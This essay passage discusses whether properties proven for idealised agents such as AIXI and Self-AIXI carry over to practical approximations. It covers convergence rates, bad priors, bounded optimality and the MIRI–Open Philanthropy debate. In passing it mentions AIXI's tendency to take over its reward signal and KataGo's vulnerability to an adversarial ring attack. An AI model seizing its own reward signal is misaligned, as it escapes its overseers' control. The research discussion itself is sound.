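The first statement is true and the second is false, although they differ only in the order of "every" and "there is". At every budget, infinitely many key lengths defeat the predictor, but none defeat the ideal. Raising b from 80 to 90 takes 1,024 times as much computing, and infinitely many key lengths still defeat the predictor.

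A convergence theorem therefore needs a rate, which specifies how much computing power is enough for a given margin of error across a whole class of problems. For example, if we estimate how often a coin lands heads from n tosses, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 1/(2√n), so 10,000 tosses are enough to keep it at or below 0.005 for every coin.

Another of the MIRI papers, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, shows how little a theorem can guarantee without a rate of convergence. Its predictor learns each outcome after a delay and eventually matches the best possible forecaster, if that forecaster is among its candidates. The delays can grow without limit. If the nth outcome arrives e^n steps late, the predictor has seen only 13 outcomes after a million steps.

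Even a known rate doesn't always settle whether a property carries over. A bound that covers the worst source, like Li and Teng's with its factor of 2^K, can be far too pessimistic for the sources a predictor will encounter, so the property may still carry over when the bound is too weak to be useful.

### An agent that predicts itself

Another strategy is to redesign the ideal so that it works more like practical systems, then prove that the new agent converges to the old one. Programs like AlphaZero search for good moves and train a network to predict the moves the search selects, so the network stores some of the results of planning. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its extreme with an agent called Self-AIXI.

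AIXI plans its whole future before each action. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future behaviour. It keeps a weighted collection of policies and gives more weight to those that predicted its past actions well. After a history h, it takes the action a that maximises

Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a), summed over all policies π and environments ν

Here ω and w are the current weights of the policies and environments, and Q is the total reward the agent can expect in ν if it takes action a and then follows π.

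Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected future reward converges to AIXI's as Self-AIXI gains experience. Its score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence likewise converges to AIXI's, which is the highest possible. This measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent's prospects don't fall much further short of the best possible after an action it avoids than after the actions it takes. To see why this matters, suppose an agent chooses each day between a certain 5 points and a room where it can pick up either 10 points or nothing. If it predicts that it would pick up the 10 points only 40% of the time, it values the room at 4 and takes the 5. In fact it would always pick up the 10, but it never enters the room, so it never sees evidence that would correct its prediction. AIXI,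 knowing what was in the room, would go in on the first day. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call such assumptions ad hoc and report a proof that Self-AIXI becomes near-optimal without them. They also define an agent, AIQI, that predicts its total future reward without a model of its environment. It takes a random action at a fixed rate, which would eventually get it into the room. If its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards, engineers can set it to come within any chosen margin of the best possible future reward. AIXI can't guarantee this for margins below a quarter of the reward scale, because it never acts at random. But if some policy can learn to do as well as possible in every environment of a class, AIXI will too, and AIQI may not. So two agents can both be near-optimal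 in some sense without sharing all their properties.

Self-AIXI also can't run on any computer, because its definition averages over all computable environments and policies. Its convergence theorem gives no rate. Catt and colleagues tested a small computable version of Self-AIXI against a small version of AIXI, using context trees and random sampling for both. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two. This is some evidence for the design, but the test didn't compare either approximation with the ideal.

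### Changing the universal computer

Converging to AIXI guarantees little until someone chooses the universal computer that defines AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter show this by constructing universal computers that give AIXI very bad priors.

The first is for an agent that will act m times, choosing between two buttons each time. The computer treats the first m bits of every program as instructions for swapping the buttons, one bit per turn. If the bit for a turn is 1, the computer swaps them before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program. All sequences of m bits have equal weight, so for every world that rewards the left button, an equally probable world rewards the right one. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI could follow any of them.

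The second construction gives a high probability to worlds where departing from a chosen policy leads to zero reward for ever. Suppose the policy is to do nothing, which earns 0.1 points per step, and AIXI is 95% sure that doing anything else brings the punishment. If the maximum reward is 1 point per step, any other action has an expected reward of at most 0.05 points per step. AIXI therefore does nothing, and never discovers that the punishment isn't real. When scored under a different prior, this AIXI's intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. An agent that converged to it would also learn to do nothing.

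One possible test is whether a property holds for every choice of universal computer. Solomonoff induction's limit on prediction errors essentially does, but AIXI's tendency to take over its reward signal does not, because the prior could make AIXI expect the punishment for touching the wire. However, failing this test is weak evidence about real machines, since nobody would deliberately give a machine such a prior. Leike and Hutter call the button-swapping computer unnatural because even its shortest program has more than m bits.

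### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different ideal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They start with a particular machine M and a class of environments E, and look for the program that scores best when it runs on that machine:

best program = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is the expected score, and it takes account of what happens in the world while the program is still calculating.

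Suppose a machine has one second to answer each question in a quiz. Half the questions are sums, which take it a tenth of a second each, and half require factoring a large number, which takes it an hour. An unlimited reasoner would answer every question. The best program for this machine works out the sums and guesses the factors. The machine can already run this program, so none of the program's properties have to carry over from an unlimited reasoner.

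This program is hard to find. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, and comparing them requires a precise account of the environments they will face. The best program also depends on the machine. If a faster machine could factor the numbers in half a second, its best program should factor them instead of guessing. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, for some fixed k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as the best program does on the original machine, provided the problems are sufficiently hard.

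Bounded optimality accounts for limited computing power, but the programs people write will usually still fall short of the best one. A program that scores almost as well as the best may behave quite differently, like the couriers who take different routes around the lake, so it may not share the best program's properties.

### Measuring a property as computing power grows

Researchers can also build approximations of increasing power and measure how much of the property each one has, but it is hard to know when to extrapolate from these measurements.

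Suppose a program attacks a cipher with a 64-bit key by trying keys in a fixed order. With a budget of 2^50 keys, it succeeds about once in 16,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts will probably all fail. With 2^64 keys, it always succeeds. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that more computing power made no difference, but they could predict exactly when the program would succeed if they knew how it worked.

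Extrapolation is therefore much safer when researchers understand what produces a trend and have reason to expect it to continue. Without that understanding, they can at least use the trend to predict the results for larger systems before measuring them. They could do this with Haque and colleagues' chess endings. In one ending, quadrupling Leela's search cut its error rate from 0.010% to 0.0015%. If quadrupling it again had the same effect, the rate would fall to about 0.0002%, which researchers could check against a tablebase.

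The tests must also include cases where the property might fail. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents would have shown steady improvement without revealing its vulnerability to the ring attack.

### Whether to start from the ideal

Open Philanthropy's reviewers and MIRI disagreed about whether to begin with ideals. The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* preferred to examine whether a particular system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and assumes that it will later take the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so on average the method values the choice at 0.5. A later version, double Q-learning,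 chooses an action with one set of estimates and values it with another, which brings the average back to 0. An ideal reasoner with exact values wouldn't make this mistake, so studying the ideal wouldn't have revealed it.

Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that such research was worthwhile, but thought other researchers would do it anyway. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), he describes MIRI's approach as "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards". The first external reviewer had complained that the program in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, the program needs about 10^308 steps when n is 10. Soares regarded the program as progress because the earlier ideals weren't computable at all.

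Some reviewers also argued that real systems would reason by heuristics, so puzzles about logical self-reference wouldn't affect them. Soares replied that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. This is plausible when the ideal fails in ordinary cases, but less so when it fails only in contrived ones. For example, no program can detect every endless loop, but programmers have useful tools that detect many. Soares could answer that an AI reasoning about its own code would routinely meet the hard cases. However, he accepts that people manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time without a theory of how to do so.

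Yudkowsky gave his view before the reviews, in an email that Soares published with his reply. He expected researchers to solve a problem first for unlimited computing power and only much later in a form that works with real machine learning. He thought the simple core of a solution would be useful in practice, but that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". Cooperation between programs that read each other's code fits this prediction, since Oesterheld's program keeps the simple idea of cooperating with those who cooperate but drops the proofs. But simplicity isn't a reliable test, because trying every key is also a simple idea and it doesn't carry over to practice.

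A similar dispute arose over Wyeth's proposal to study the limitations of agents within the mathematics of AIXI. A commenter objected that a proof about one approximation doesn't carry over to another without a further theorem, and Wyeth called this a good point. The objection doesn't always hold, since Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable agents covers a huge range of approximations at once. However, nobody has a general method for finding conditions like theirs.
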